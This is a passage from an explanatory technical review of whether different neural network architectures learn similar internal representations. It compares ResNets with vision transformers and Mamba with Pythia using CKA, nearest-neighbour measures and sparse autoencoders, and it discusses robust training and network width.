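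Data are decisive in these derivations, but the result also depends on the objective. The objective sets a target for the dot products, so the matrix Q from the linear network is no longer free. An objective that constrains only a network's outputs does not fix the dot products in its hidden layers. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the geometry is largely independent of architecture, but their proofs cover only word embeddings, which give "May" the same vector as a month and as a verb, whereas language models can use context to separate the two.

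Identifiability theorems offer a more general guarantee that, for some supervised and self-supervised objectives, all networks that reach the global optimum have the same representation, up to simple transformations. Simon and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only under particular assumptions about how the data were generated.

### The fractured-representation objection

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that high performance is poor evidence of good internal structure. They compared two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so every hidden neuron can be displayed as an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second, which had the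 same architecture, from random weights using SGD to match the first network's output.

The finished pictures look identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The SGD network has irregular patterns and no symmetry until the output layer. Changing single weights in the bred network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while the same changes in the SGD network distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured and entangled because it computes the two halves of the face separately, yet the computations interfere with each other. The disorder remained when the researchers used principal components and random directions in weight space to check whether a different choice of axes might reveal hidden order.

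The two networks are more consistent with contravariance theory than they first appear. Their outputs match, but the SGD network contains far more distinct patterns than the picture requires, so it is probably not minimal, and drawing one skull is not a very difficult task. The comparison is also between SGD and a very different search process, so it doesn't show whether two SGD networks would be fractured in the same way, which is the more relevant question for convergence among today's models.

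More data might fix this problem. Kumar and colleagues allow that a network trained on trillions of skull images might discover symmetry. They note that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, and that GPT-4 can do both. GPT-4 may have one general procedure for adding, or it may have more separate procedures that cover more cases. We cannot tell which from its answers alone.

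### What the arguments predict

| Argument | Data | Objective | Width | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask | More variety raises similarity | Broad objectives raise similarity | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Capacity and simplicity | Must be plentiful | Optima must be similar | Raises similarity | Matters less as networks grow |
| SGD in linear networks | Invertible changes to inputs have no effect | Targets must be the same | No effect above a minimum | No effect |
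| Contravariance | Matters through the difficulty of the task | Task must be the same and hard | Unused neurons weaken the guarantee | Layers must correspond |
| Infinite width | Sets the limit | Sets the limit | Reduces differences between random starts | Sets the limit |
| Co-occurrence | Decisive | Must capture pairwise statistics | Adds finer detail | Little effect |

A rise in similarity with width would fit both the capacity argument and infinite-width theory. To distinguish them, researchers would have to compare wide networks of different architectures, whose representations should become more similar under the capacity argument but need not under infinite-width theory. The role of the objective could be tested by comparing networks trained on different but equally broad sets of tasks. The multitask argument predicts that these networks will be similar, while contravariance theory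 does not guarantee it. Changing the co-occurrence statistics while keeping the architecture and objective fixed would test the data-side theory. The skull networks suggest also comparing models that perform equally well but have different training histories, because any theory in which performance alone produces similarity predicts that their representations will match.

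## Layer-by-layer comparisons of convolutional networks and vision transformers

If the capacity argument is right, large networks trained on enough data should learn similar representations even if their architectures differ. Convolutional networks and vision transformers are a natural test of this because they combine information across an image in very different ways.

### How each architecture combines information

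A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 positions, and uses the same weights at every position. The region of the image that can influence a neuron, its receptive field, therefore grows with depth. After L layers with 3 by 3 windows, it is 2L + 1 pixels wide, which is 3 pixels in the first layer and 21 in the tenth. At that rate, covering an image 224 pixels wide would take 112 layers. Real networks need fewer because they also shrink the grid of positions in several steps.

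A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them. Each patch becomes a vector, or token, and many ViTs add a class token, an extra vector from which the network reads its answer. A self-attention head then computes a new vector for token i,

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where vⱼ is a vector derived from token j. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive, sum to 1 and depend on the image. Nothing in the formula favours nearby patches, so even the first layer can combine opposite corners. A standard ViT also avoids the step-by-step shrinking of a convolutional network, as *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) points out.

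### The 2021 comparison

Raghu and colleagues compared two ResNets, of 50 and 152 layers, to four ViTs of different sizes. They trained most of the networks on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, and some only on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million. They computed CKA between pairs of layers on 10,240 images and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The paper's layer counts include intermediate steps such as normalization, so they exceed the depths in the networks' names.

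Similarity scores between layers of the same ViT were fairly uniform, and even the lowest and highest layers were much alike. The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, with much lower similarity between lower and higher layers.

They then compared every ResNet layer with every ViT layer. The lower half of the ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the upper half matched roughly the next third. The highest ViT layers did not closely match any ResNet layer. In other pairs, the lowest 60 layers of the smaller ResNet matched about 25 layers of ViT-B/32, and the lowest 100 layers of the larger ResNet matched the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14. The two designs therefore seem to compute some of the same representations in the same order, but the ResNet uses more layers to do so.

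Receptive fields are a plausible reason for the differences between ViT and ResNet representations. Raghu and colleagues measured how far each attention head reaches by averaging the distance between patches, weighted by the attention between them, over 5,000 images. The lowest ViT layers had both local heads, which mostly combine nearby patches, and global heads, which draw on the whole image. In the highest layers, every head was global. They then grouped heads from the first block of a ViT by average distance and compared each group's representations with those of the lower ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the average distance grew.

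All these heads belong to one network, so differences in data or objective can't explain the trend. But a head that averages over the whole image also loses more pixel detail, and Cui and colleagues found that early layers can score high just by preserving pixel similarity. Repeating the test on untrained networks would help separate the two explanations.

### Local attention depends on data

A ResNet's early layers are local by design, whereas a ViT has to learn local attention. When Raghu and colleagues trained the two largest ViTs only on ImageNet, the lowest layers did not develop local attention heads, and the networks were much less accurate than after training on JFT-300M. The smaller ViT-B/32 did develop local heads on ImageNet and was about equally accurate with either training set. The amount of data a ViT needs to learn local attention therefore seems to depend on its size.

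Another experiment compared ViTs trained on subsets of JFT-300M with the same models trained on all of it. With 3 percent of the images, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the fully trained models. The higher layers needed far more data to become similar, especially in the larger model. This is consistent with the ImageNet result, since 3 percent of JFT-300M is still about 9 million images, seven times as many as in ImageNet.

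### Skip connections

Skip connections are a simpler explanation for the uniformity within ViTs than a shared way of processing images across layers. Each block adds its output f(z) to its input z, which the skip connection carries forward unchanged. If f(z) is small compared with z, consecutive layers will be similar whatever the block computes.

Suppose each block adds a vector at right angles to the running vector. If the running vector is always three times as long as the added one, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after twelve blocks is (1 + 1/9)⁻⁶ ≈ 0.53. If the added vector is always as long as the running vector, the similarity falls to 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.02.

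ResNets also have skip connections, but Raghu and colleagues found that the ratio ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖, which compares the size of the skip connection's contribution z with that of the block's output f(z), was much higher throughout ViTs. In the first half of the ViTs, the class token passed through mostly unchanged while the blocks altered the patch tokens, and in the second half this reversed.

They also tested the explanation by training ViTs without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then had little similarity to the layers after it. Removing the connections from a block in the middle of the network reduced accuracy by 4 percent. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the maps of finished networks, because only one part of the architecture changed.

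In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the class token's vectors at two layers of a small vision transformer, DeiT-S, for the same image. Rotating a layer's axes would generally change this score but not CKA, yet the two measures followed the same trend across layers. The layers therefore share nearly the same axes, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the skip connections. They also found that, in a simple nine-layer network, the two measures agreed only when the network had skip connections.

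ViTs are also "uniform" only relative to ResNets. In the DeiT-S trained on ImageNet, similarity fell quickly as layers got further apart, and the class-token vectors of distant layers were almost at right angles. Similarity within a network is also no evidence of similarity between networks, because two ViTs could each keep nearly the same representation from bottom to top and still have completely different representations from each other.

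### Differences besides attention

Some of the contrast between ResNets and ViTs comes from how they produce their output rather than from attention. A ResNet averages its final activations over all positions, while the standard ViT reads its class token. In the higher layers of the standard ViT, each patch token closely resembled the patch at its own location, whereas ResNet activations were much less tied to location. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with averaging instead of a class token, the link to location weakened, and a linear classifier could recognize the image from a single patch token in the higher layers, as it could with the ResNet. The class token may also explain why the highest ViT layers had no match in the ResNet, since Raghu and colleagues suspect that those layers mainly process it.

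A network may not need attention to learn ViT-like representations. MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor attention, and combines image patches through fully connected layers. In a preliminary comparison, its representations behaved more like a ViT's than a ResNet's. Like a ViT, it divides the image into patches and can combine information from the whole image in its early layers, so these features could matter more than attention.

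The 2021 study also covers only six main networks, too few to estimate how large the effect of architecture is in general. Surveys of dozens of public models are better suited to that. Width probably didn't inflate the study's CKA scores, because it used a minibatch version of the debiased estimator and got the same results with batches of 128 images as with 1,024. But it had no shuffled baseline, and debiasing doesn't remove similarity that comes from the input pixels or the influence of a few dominant directions.

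A single similarity score can also hide differences in what two networks represent. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared a ResNet-50 with a small ViT, both trained on ImageNet. Their method splits a layer's activations into a small number of visual concepts, each corresponding to a group of image patches, and tests whether a linear regression can predict those concepts from the other network's activations. Most scores were above 0.6 in the layer before the output, but the ResNet had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that the regression could not recover from the ViT. The ViT-based prediction responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. The concept mattered to the ResNet's decisions, even though the two networks were about equally accurate. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature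 Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, also point out that a high CKA doesn't show which features two representations share.

### Different routes and different final representations

Networks can reach the same final representation through different intermediate steps. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, give the example of sorting objects by shape and colour. One network might sort by shape first and another by colour, but both would end with the same groups.

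They compared routes in vision models using information imbalance, a measure based on nearest neighbours:

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A).

With N images, unrelated representations have an average neighbour rank of about N/2, so Δ is about 1 regardless of width. Identical neighbourhoods give a value near 0. Δ from A to B can differ from Δ from B to A, because B may contain information that A lacks.

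The fairest comparison was between a ViT with 304 million parameters and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with 350 million, both trained to classify ImageNet images. The study also included two transformers trained with other objectives, the self-supervised DINOv2 and iGPT, which predicts the next pixel. Except in iGPT, early, middle and late layers generally matched best with layers at the same position in other networks. This agrees with the 2021 finding that the order is similar, but three broad positions are too coarse to test whether ConvNeXt also needs more layers than a ViT to reach the same point.

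The transformers changed smoothly from layer to layer, while ConvNeXt changed irregularly. Its imbalance with its own middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, rose to 0.3 at layer 6 and fell below 0.2 again at layer 7. For some image classes, a linear probe's accuracy also jumped up and down between neighbouring layers. ConvNeXts trained with self-supervised objectives changed more smoothly, though still less smoothly than the transformers, so convolution may not be the only cause. Mahaut and Baroni say further tests are needed to separate the effects of data and training loss.

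The final representations were only partly alike. For a picture of a dog, the late layers of ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2 shared two of the three nearest neighbours in a set of 100,000 images. Across 10,000 images, however, the imbalance between the late layers of DINOv2 and ConvNeXt was about 0.5 in both directions. This means that an image's nearest neighbour in one model was, on average, about the 2,500th nearest in the other, although a minority of very poor matches can raise this average a lot.

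ViT, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, were both trained as classifiers, and their late layers grouped images less by colour, edges and texture than their early layers did. DINOv2 and iGPT, which are also transformers, retained this grouping. Architecture therefore also did not determine which information the late layers kept, and the pattern suggests an effect of the training objective.

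### Vision state-space models

*Norm or Direction?* (Yu and Park, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern when comparing VMamba-T, a vision state-space model, with MambaOut-T, a modern convolutional network. Their early representations were similar, but their final ones differed. VMamba scans the image in four directions and carries information in a recurrent state of fixed size, while MambaOut uses 7-by-7 convolutions with gates that control what passes through. Both shrink the image in four stages, and they reach 81.3 and 81.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

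CKA between VMamba and MambaOut was high in the early stages and low in VMamba's final stage, which also differed from VMamba's own earlier blocks. The paper traced the difference to the length and direction of the token vectors. With every token rescaled to the same length, classifying images from single tokens gave an average accuracy of 52.5 percent for VMamba and 31.5 percent for MambaOut. VMamba therefore stores more of its class information in the direction of its vectors, while MambaOut relies more on their length.

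This is good evidence that equally accurate networks can end up with different representations, but it doesn't show that the state-space mechanism is responsible. VMamba's longest vectors tend to lie in the background of the image, and they still did after Yu and Park removed the scanning module and retrained the network. Yu and Park acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the state-space part from that of the surrounding design. CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance, so the unusual vector lengths may also exaggerate the gap in the final stage.

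### Robust training

A stricter training requirement can make different architectures learn more similar representations. Adversarial training changes each image, within a distance ε, in the way that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to predict the correct label anyway. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) found that similarity between architectures rises as networks become more robust to such changes.

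They also argued that ordinary comparisons overstate similarity, because features that occur together in images make networks look alike. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects their tails. Most cat pictures contain both, so the networks respond to the same pictures for different reasons. The two can be distinguished by altering a picture of a toucan until the tail network represents it as it represents a cat. The ear network doesn't respond to the resulting picture of a toucan with a cat's tail.

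Nine ImageNet architectures had an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary images and much less on images altered in this way. But for networks without robust training, the altered image looks almost unchanged to a person, so the test partly measures whether one network responds to another's subtle patterns.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, used a similar method on ResNets and VGGs, an older convolutional design without skip connections. The ResNets were quite similar to one another after ordinary training, and similarity was high across both designs after adversarial training.

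Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) later tested the claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* and found that it holds only in part. On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on four different measures, so the result is not specific to CKA. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, only the neighbour-based measure correlated significantly with robustness when networks were compared on ordinary images. When they were compared on altered images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. All the networks were convolutional, so the study doesn't show whether robust training would also make ResNets and ViTs more similar to each other.

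The ImageNet result fits contravariance theory, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. It fits less well with the idea that representations become more alike because networks perform better. ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 75.8 percent without adversarial training to 62.8 percent at the strongest setting (ε = 3), while its representations became more similar to those of other architectures.

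The networks' predictions on ordinary images also agreed less often as robustness increased. Lower accuracy could explain some of this, since two networks that misclassify the same image can choose different wrong classes. But when Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final classification layers of the most robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, agreement rose even though accuracy fell further. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the original classification layers, which produced different predictions from similar representations.

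## Layer-by-layer comparisons of transformers, state-space models and recurrent networks

Language models allow a better-controlled test of architecture than most vision models do, because networks that handle context in very different ways have been trained on the same text. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which are transformers, and the original Mamba models, which are state-space models, were both trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text. They also share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into words and word fragments (tokens), so researchers can compare the two models' vectors token by token. The 1.4-billion-parameter versions have the same width, 2,048 neurons. However, Pythia has 24 layers and Mamba has 48, and their training settings may differ, so comparing them only approximates a controlled experiment.

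### How the architectures carry context

A transformer keeps information about every earlier token. Each attention head computes a weighted sum of token vectors, as in a vision transformer, but here it includes only the current token and earlier ones. The weight of token j at position t depends on how well token j's "key" matches token t's "query". The head can retrieve a name from 500 tokens back as directly as the previous word, but the memory it needs grows with the length of the text.

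An LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older recurrent design, has a memory of fixed size. At each token it updates a vector c:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and gₜ is new content. The gates fₜ and iₜ, with values between 0 and 1, set how much old content to keep and how much new content to write. They depend on the current token and on the layer's own output for the previous token.

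*Mamba* (2023) introduced a recurrent layer whose gates do not depend on its previous outputs. In the later version Mamba-2, each head's state is a matrix S:

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + Δₜbₜxₜᵀ.

The layer computes the gate Δₜ from the current token's representation. A large Δₜ nearly overwrites the state with the current token, and a small one preserves the existing state. The layer reads the state by multiplying it by another vector, cₜ.

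Because the gates don't depend on previous outputs, the state unrolls into a weighted sum over earlier tokens, much like attention. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, developed this connection between state-space models and variants of attention. In the notation of Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, the weight of token j at position t is

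Δⱼ⟨cₜ, bⱼ⟩ · aⱼ₊₁aⱼ₊₂…aₜ.

The dot product ⟨cₜ, bⱼ⟩ plays the same role as the match between query and key, while the product of the a's reduces the weight of older tokens. If every a is 0.99, a token loses over 99 percent of its weight in 500 steps. RWKV, another recurrent language model, also averages earlier tokens with weights that decay over time.

In transformers, Mamba and RWKV, each layer adds its output to the token's residual stream. This gives researchers the same kind of vector to compare after every layer, even though the layers compute their outputs differently. A standard LSTM has no residual stream, since each layer's output replaces its input, and the studies below leave it out. (LSTMs did fall short of transformers and Mamba in an experiment on numbers, which a later section covers.)

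### One dominant direction

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared the residual streams of two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, with those of Mamba models of the same sizes, Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B, on about 500,000 tokens of educational web text. In the transformers, the first principal component explained a disproportionate share of the variance. In the Mamba models, the variance was spread much more evenly across components. The same difference appeared at other model sizes and with two more transformer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

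They also measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions a representation uses. It is defined as exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the representation matrix divided by the sum of all its singular values. A representation that uses 100 directions equally has an effective rank of 100. The state-space models had a higher effective rank than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers.

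In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) averaged each model's vectors over short texts and found an even larger difference. In the middle layers of four transformers, two directions accounted for 98 to 99.8 percent of the variance. In Mamba, two directions accounted for 10 to 20 percent, rising to 56 percent at the final layer. The first token may explain part of the transformer pattern, because in three of the four transformers it always had the longest vector in the middle layer and so could dominate the average. Repeating both comparisons without first tokens would show how much of the difference remains.

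The best evidence that attention causes the dominant direction comes from Jamba2, a hybrid that mixes attention layers with Mamba layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the first component's share rose and the effective rank fell after each attention layer, and that the following Mamba layers gradually reversed both changes. Both kinds of layer shared the same training data and objective, so neither can explain the difference. However, this evidence comes from only one hybrid, and nobody retrained it with the attention layers moved or removed.

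### Similar capacity despite different geometry

Transformers might store less information if one direction dominates their representations. To test this, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained a small network for each layer to compress the representation to r numbers and then reconstruct it. They replaced one token's representation with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The size of the change followed a similar pattern across layers in Pythia and Mamba, except in Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive.

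The two models agree better on which layers are hard to compress than on how much damage compression does. The correlation between their damage curves was 0.86 at r = 64 and 0.91 at r = 512. The concordance coefficient, which also penalizes differences in level, was only 0.64 at r = 64 and 0.83 at r = 512.

The researchers also trained linear probes on facts from Wikipedia sentences, such as the continent or occupation that a sentence mentions. They restricted each probe to r directions by writing its weight matrix as a product AB with inner dimension r. For the same r, the probes were about equally accurate on both architectures. Removing the top principal components also lowered accuracy about equally on both, so the dominant direction in transformers doesn't seem to hold extra factual information.

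These probes had a fairly easy task, though, because they read the vector at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Europe" in a sentence about Europe. A probe could succeed largely by recognizing that word, which both models receive as input. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how the models represent facts they have to recall.

### Whitened CKA

CKA gives most weight to the directions with the highest variance, so a transformer's dominant direction can determine its score. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore whitened the representations first, replacing each layer's activations X with XΣ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. This divides the activations along each principal direction by the square root of their variance, so a direction with variance 100 shrinks tenfold and one with variance 0.01 grows tenfold.

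They estimated Σ for each model and layer from 10,000 tokens of general text, and used the same Σ when comparing sentences about a single relation, such as "continent". Whitening each relation separately would have given every direction within it equal variance and erased the geometry they wanted to compare.

Whitened CKA between Mamba and Pythia was high within single relations but much lower over general text. Without whitening, CKA between the best-matching layers was also higher within relations, averaging 0.78 compared with 0.52 over general text. The paper concludes that the two architectures organize specific topics similarly but arrange the overall representation space differently.

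I think the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The paper's formula is for ordinary CKA, without debiasing or a shuffled baseline. On general text, whitening both models turns CKA into the average squared canonical correlation, which for unrelated representations is about d/n, or 0.2 with 2,048 neurons and 10,000 tokens. Each relation has at most about 1,000 facts. With 1,000 facts, the chance level would be 0.67 if the variance stayed evenly spread within the relation. The true chance level is probably lower, because sentences about one relation vary in fewer directions, but it could still explain part of the gap. Scores hardly changed between random samples, but that check would not detect a bias that is the same in every sample.

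The unwhitened gap is less vulnerable to this problem, because a dominant direction lowers the effective dimension and therefore the chance level. But repeated answers could raise both versions of the score within a relation. If hundreds of sentences each mention one of a few continents, two models will look similar as long as both group the vectors by continent name.

How activations are scaled matters just as much for RWKV. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction-tuned versions of RWKV-4 and Pythia with the same tokenizer, depth and width. Linear CKA on the raw activations averaged only 0.05 between layers at the same depth. But affine maps fitted between the two models' standardized activations predicted about half of the variance on new text. A low CKA on raw activations therefore does not mean that two architectures encode unrelated information.

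The correspondence was also close enough to join parts of the two models. The researchers ran the first five layers of Pythia, converted the output with a small trained network, and passed it through the last 27 layers of RWKV. This combination did about as well as RWKV alone on multiple-choice questions. However, no combination matched Pythia, and word prediction became much worse on Wikipedia text, which the converter had not been trained on.

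### Neighbours across depth

Architectures look more similar when compared by nearest neighbours. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz computed mKNN on 10,000 tokens with k = 10, where chance is 0.001. Overlap between Pythia and Mamba was high at the same relative depth, such as layer 12 of 24 in Pythia and layer 24 of 48 in Mamba. The two Falcon models showed the same pattern. Pythia comes to match Mamba early in training, which the section on checkpoints covers. Some of this overlap may come from word identity, since a token's nearest neighbours can include the same word in other sentences.

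Gabriel and colleagues reduced but did not remove that problem by comparing whole texts. They averaged each model's token vectors over each of 160 short prose texts, then measured how often a text had the same nearest neighbour in two models. The rate expected by chance is 0.006.

At the final layer, the match rate averaged 0.230 for pairs that included Mamba and 0.388 for pairs of transformers. On a second set of texts, the averages were 0.306 and 0.474. At 75 percent of depth, the gap was only 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second. Pairs that include Mamba therefore match about as well as pairs of transformers at that depth, and the architectures differ mainly in how they prepare their output.

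Three of the four transformers, including Pythia, reorganized their neighbourhoods strongly in the last layer, and they did so in similar ways. Mamba changed less and in a different way. All four pairs that included Mamba ranked below all six transformer pairs in similarity on both sets of texts, so Pythia's final layer matched transformers trained on other data better than it matched Mamba, which was trained on the same data. On this measure, architecture mattered more than training data. But the study had only one state-space model, and averaging over tokens may put it at a disadvantage, since Mamba's last-token vector separated text categories better than its average did.

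Linear maps again reduced the difference. Gabriel and colleagues fitted a map from each model to every other and tested whether it could find the matching text among 32 new ones. The map between Mamba and the transformer SmolLM2 did best, finding the match 97 percent of the time. Rotation can't explain Mamba's low match rate, because it leaves nearest neighbours unchanged. Mamba may stretch or shift its representations differently, or differ in details too fine to affect a choice among 32 texts.

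### How representations change from layer to layer

Hoang and colleagues tracked representations through the layers of 21 language models, using texts of 2,000 tokens. At each layer, they measured the effective rank of a text's token vectors as a fraction of the maximum possible. They also replaced selected weights with random ones to see which patterns came from training.

| Group | Peak rank | Share of peak kept at output | Output rank, trained | Output rank, random weights |
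|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.476 | 87% | 0.416 | 0.233 |
| State-space and related recurrent models | 0.493 | 55% | 0.274 | 0.705 |
| Hybrids | 0.495 | 56% | 0.281 | 0.689 |

Transformers keep most of their token diversity until the output, while Mamba models lose most of theirs in the late layers. With random weights, Mamba models keep more than transformers do, so the late-layer loss depends on what the model learned and is not forced by Mamba's design. The contrast is just as strong in a nearly controlled comparison of two models, in which Pythia-1.4B kept 93 percent of its peak rank and Mamba-1.4B kept 35 percent.

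Recurrence does not always lead to compression either. DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which update a fixed-size state by a different rule, kept over 90 percent, and RWKV-7 kept 63 percent.

The same study measured how steadily representations move through the layers. It compared the change in direction from one layer to the next with the total variation across all layers. A score of 0 means every layer makes the same update. Among 24-layer models, Pythia and another transformer scored 0.29 and 0.32, while RWKV-7 and four other recurrent models scored 0.24 to 0.26. Mamba scored 0.16, but it has 48 layers and the score tends to fall with depth, so comparing it directly with Pythia would be misleading.

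Individual layer updates have a similar structure in transformers and state-space models. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, predicted each token's next-layer vector from its current vector alone, using maps fitted to similar tokens. In Pythia (a transformer) and Mamba (a state-space model), the predicted update pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the real one. The prediction error pointed in other directions, and tokens with larger errors had larger changes in the model's output when Yoo substituted the prediction. This is partly expected, since a worse approximation should change the output more. The result also doesn't mean that context matters little, because a token's current vector already contains context from earlier layers.

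### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to identify the properties of the text that two models represent, which similar neighbourhoods do not reveal. A sparse autoencoder writes each representation x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It computes the strength of feature i as fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and reconstructs x as Σfᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. A training penalty keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. One feature might respond to opening brackets and another to return statements in code.

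In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) were the first to compare transformers and Mamba by matching individual features. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features for every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M and recorded the features' activity on a million tokens. They then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

The best correlation in Mamba averaged 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeated the search in a second Pythia with a different random start, which gave 0.76. Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. Most of the mismatch therefore came from the autoencoders and random starts, and changing the architecture added only 0.02. The true difference may be somewhat larger, because the search in Mamba covered about 590,000 features, twice as many as the search in the second Pythia.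 When they tried to match individual neurons instead, they found almost no similarity.

Simple features matched best, especially those that respond to a single token. Features for more abstract patterns usually had lower correlations, both between architectures and between the two Pythia models. Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 most likely matched one around Mamba's layer 10. Repeating the experiment with RWKV gave nearly the same results, with slightly lower correlations.

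Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report much stronger agreement in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and found that 99.98 percent of Mamba features were "aligned" to a Pythia feature. They measured alignment with Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

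The headline figure depends on the threshold. Nagaraj and colleagues counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, after seeing that all the best matches scored between 0.234 and 0.412. Even at 0.412, two features active on equally many tokens would each share only 58 percent of those tokens with the other. The study had no chance baseline, and two unrelated features that are each active on a random 52 percent of tokens would score 0.35. The Pythia dictionary was larger, with 32,768 features to Mamba's 12,288, so each Mamba feature had more candidate matches. The study therefore adds little to the evidence from Wang and colleagues, whose second Pythia model provides a meaningful standard for comparison.

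Methods that look for matches can also miss features found in only one architecture. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes this problem in standard crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models. Their training objective favours shared features because these help reconstruct both models' activations.

### Differences in the recurrent state

Mamba's residual stream contains only part of the information the model stores. In an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, while each layer's recurrent state has 128 × 64 × 128, or about a million. Similarity scores computed on the residual stream reflect information from the recurrent state only after a layer has read it out.

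Wang and colleagues found such a difference in how the models continue repeated sequences. After "Mary Smith", a later "Mary" should make "Smith" more likely. In a transformer, one attention head passes information about "Mary" to the position of "Smith". When "Mary" appears again, another head attends to that position and copies "Smith". To find the equivalent in Mamba, they replaced parts of its state with values from a prompt containing a different surname. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score for the right word far more than replacing it in any other layer.

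Mamba uses much the same procedure, but one token later. A short convolution combines "Mary" and "Smith" and writes them into the state at the token after "Smith". The delay also appeared in another task, where the model had to identify who received an object. Mamba could have written the information immediately, and the authors don't know why it learned to wait.

The information in Mamba's state can also determine whether it answers correctly. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models a name, then a phonebook, and asked for that person's number. Because the name comes first, the model only needs to keep one number. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew longer. Putting the word "target" before the correct entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

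Without the extra word, it took nearly ten layers before an entry's relevance was fully readable from the residual stream. The gates reflected it only several layers later, after some of the layers that needed it had already updated their states. When the researchers scaled up the gates for the ten digits of the correct number, accuracy became nearly perfect, and when they scaled them down, it fell to nearly zero. A comparison of residual streams could therefore find that Mamba and a transformer both recognize the right entry, even though Mamba then fails to store it.

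The difference becomes visible in the residual stream once a model reads from its memory. Hoang and colleagues gave models 35 key-value pairs followed by a query, and trained linear probes on the last token to predict where in the list the answer was. For answers in the middle of the list, the probes were right 98 percent of the time in hybrids, 88 percent in transformers, and 41 percent in state-space and related recurrent models. Mamba2Attn, which adds attention to Mamba-2, had a final-layer accuracy of 91 percent, compared with 55 percent for a Mamba-2 of the same size and training data, although the two lost token diversity to a similar extent. Short texts seldom require this kind of lookup, so similarity scores computed on them can miss one of the largest practical differences between the architectures.

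## Training experiments that vary width and depth

Mamba has twice as many layers as the Pythia model of the same size, so some of the difference between them could come from depth. To isolate the effect of size, researchers train families of networks with the same general design, data and objective but different widths or depths. Most of these experiments use image classifiers small enough to train many times from different random initial weights.

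### Wider networks from different random starts

Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The standard version had eleven convolutional layers with 64 to 512 filters each, where a filter is a set of weights that the layer applies at every position in the image. Networks in the other groups had from a quarter to seven times as many filters in every layer. Within each group, they measured the PWCCA distance (one minus the similarity) between the final layers of every pair of networks. This distance decreased as the networks got wider.

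Distance and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 across pairs of networks, and Morcos and colleagues suggest that similarity could predict accuracy without a separate validation set. But accuracy and similarity both rose with width, so the correlation doesn't show that more similar networks of the same width are more accurate.

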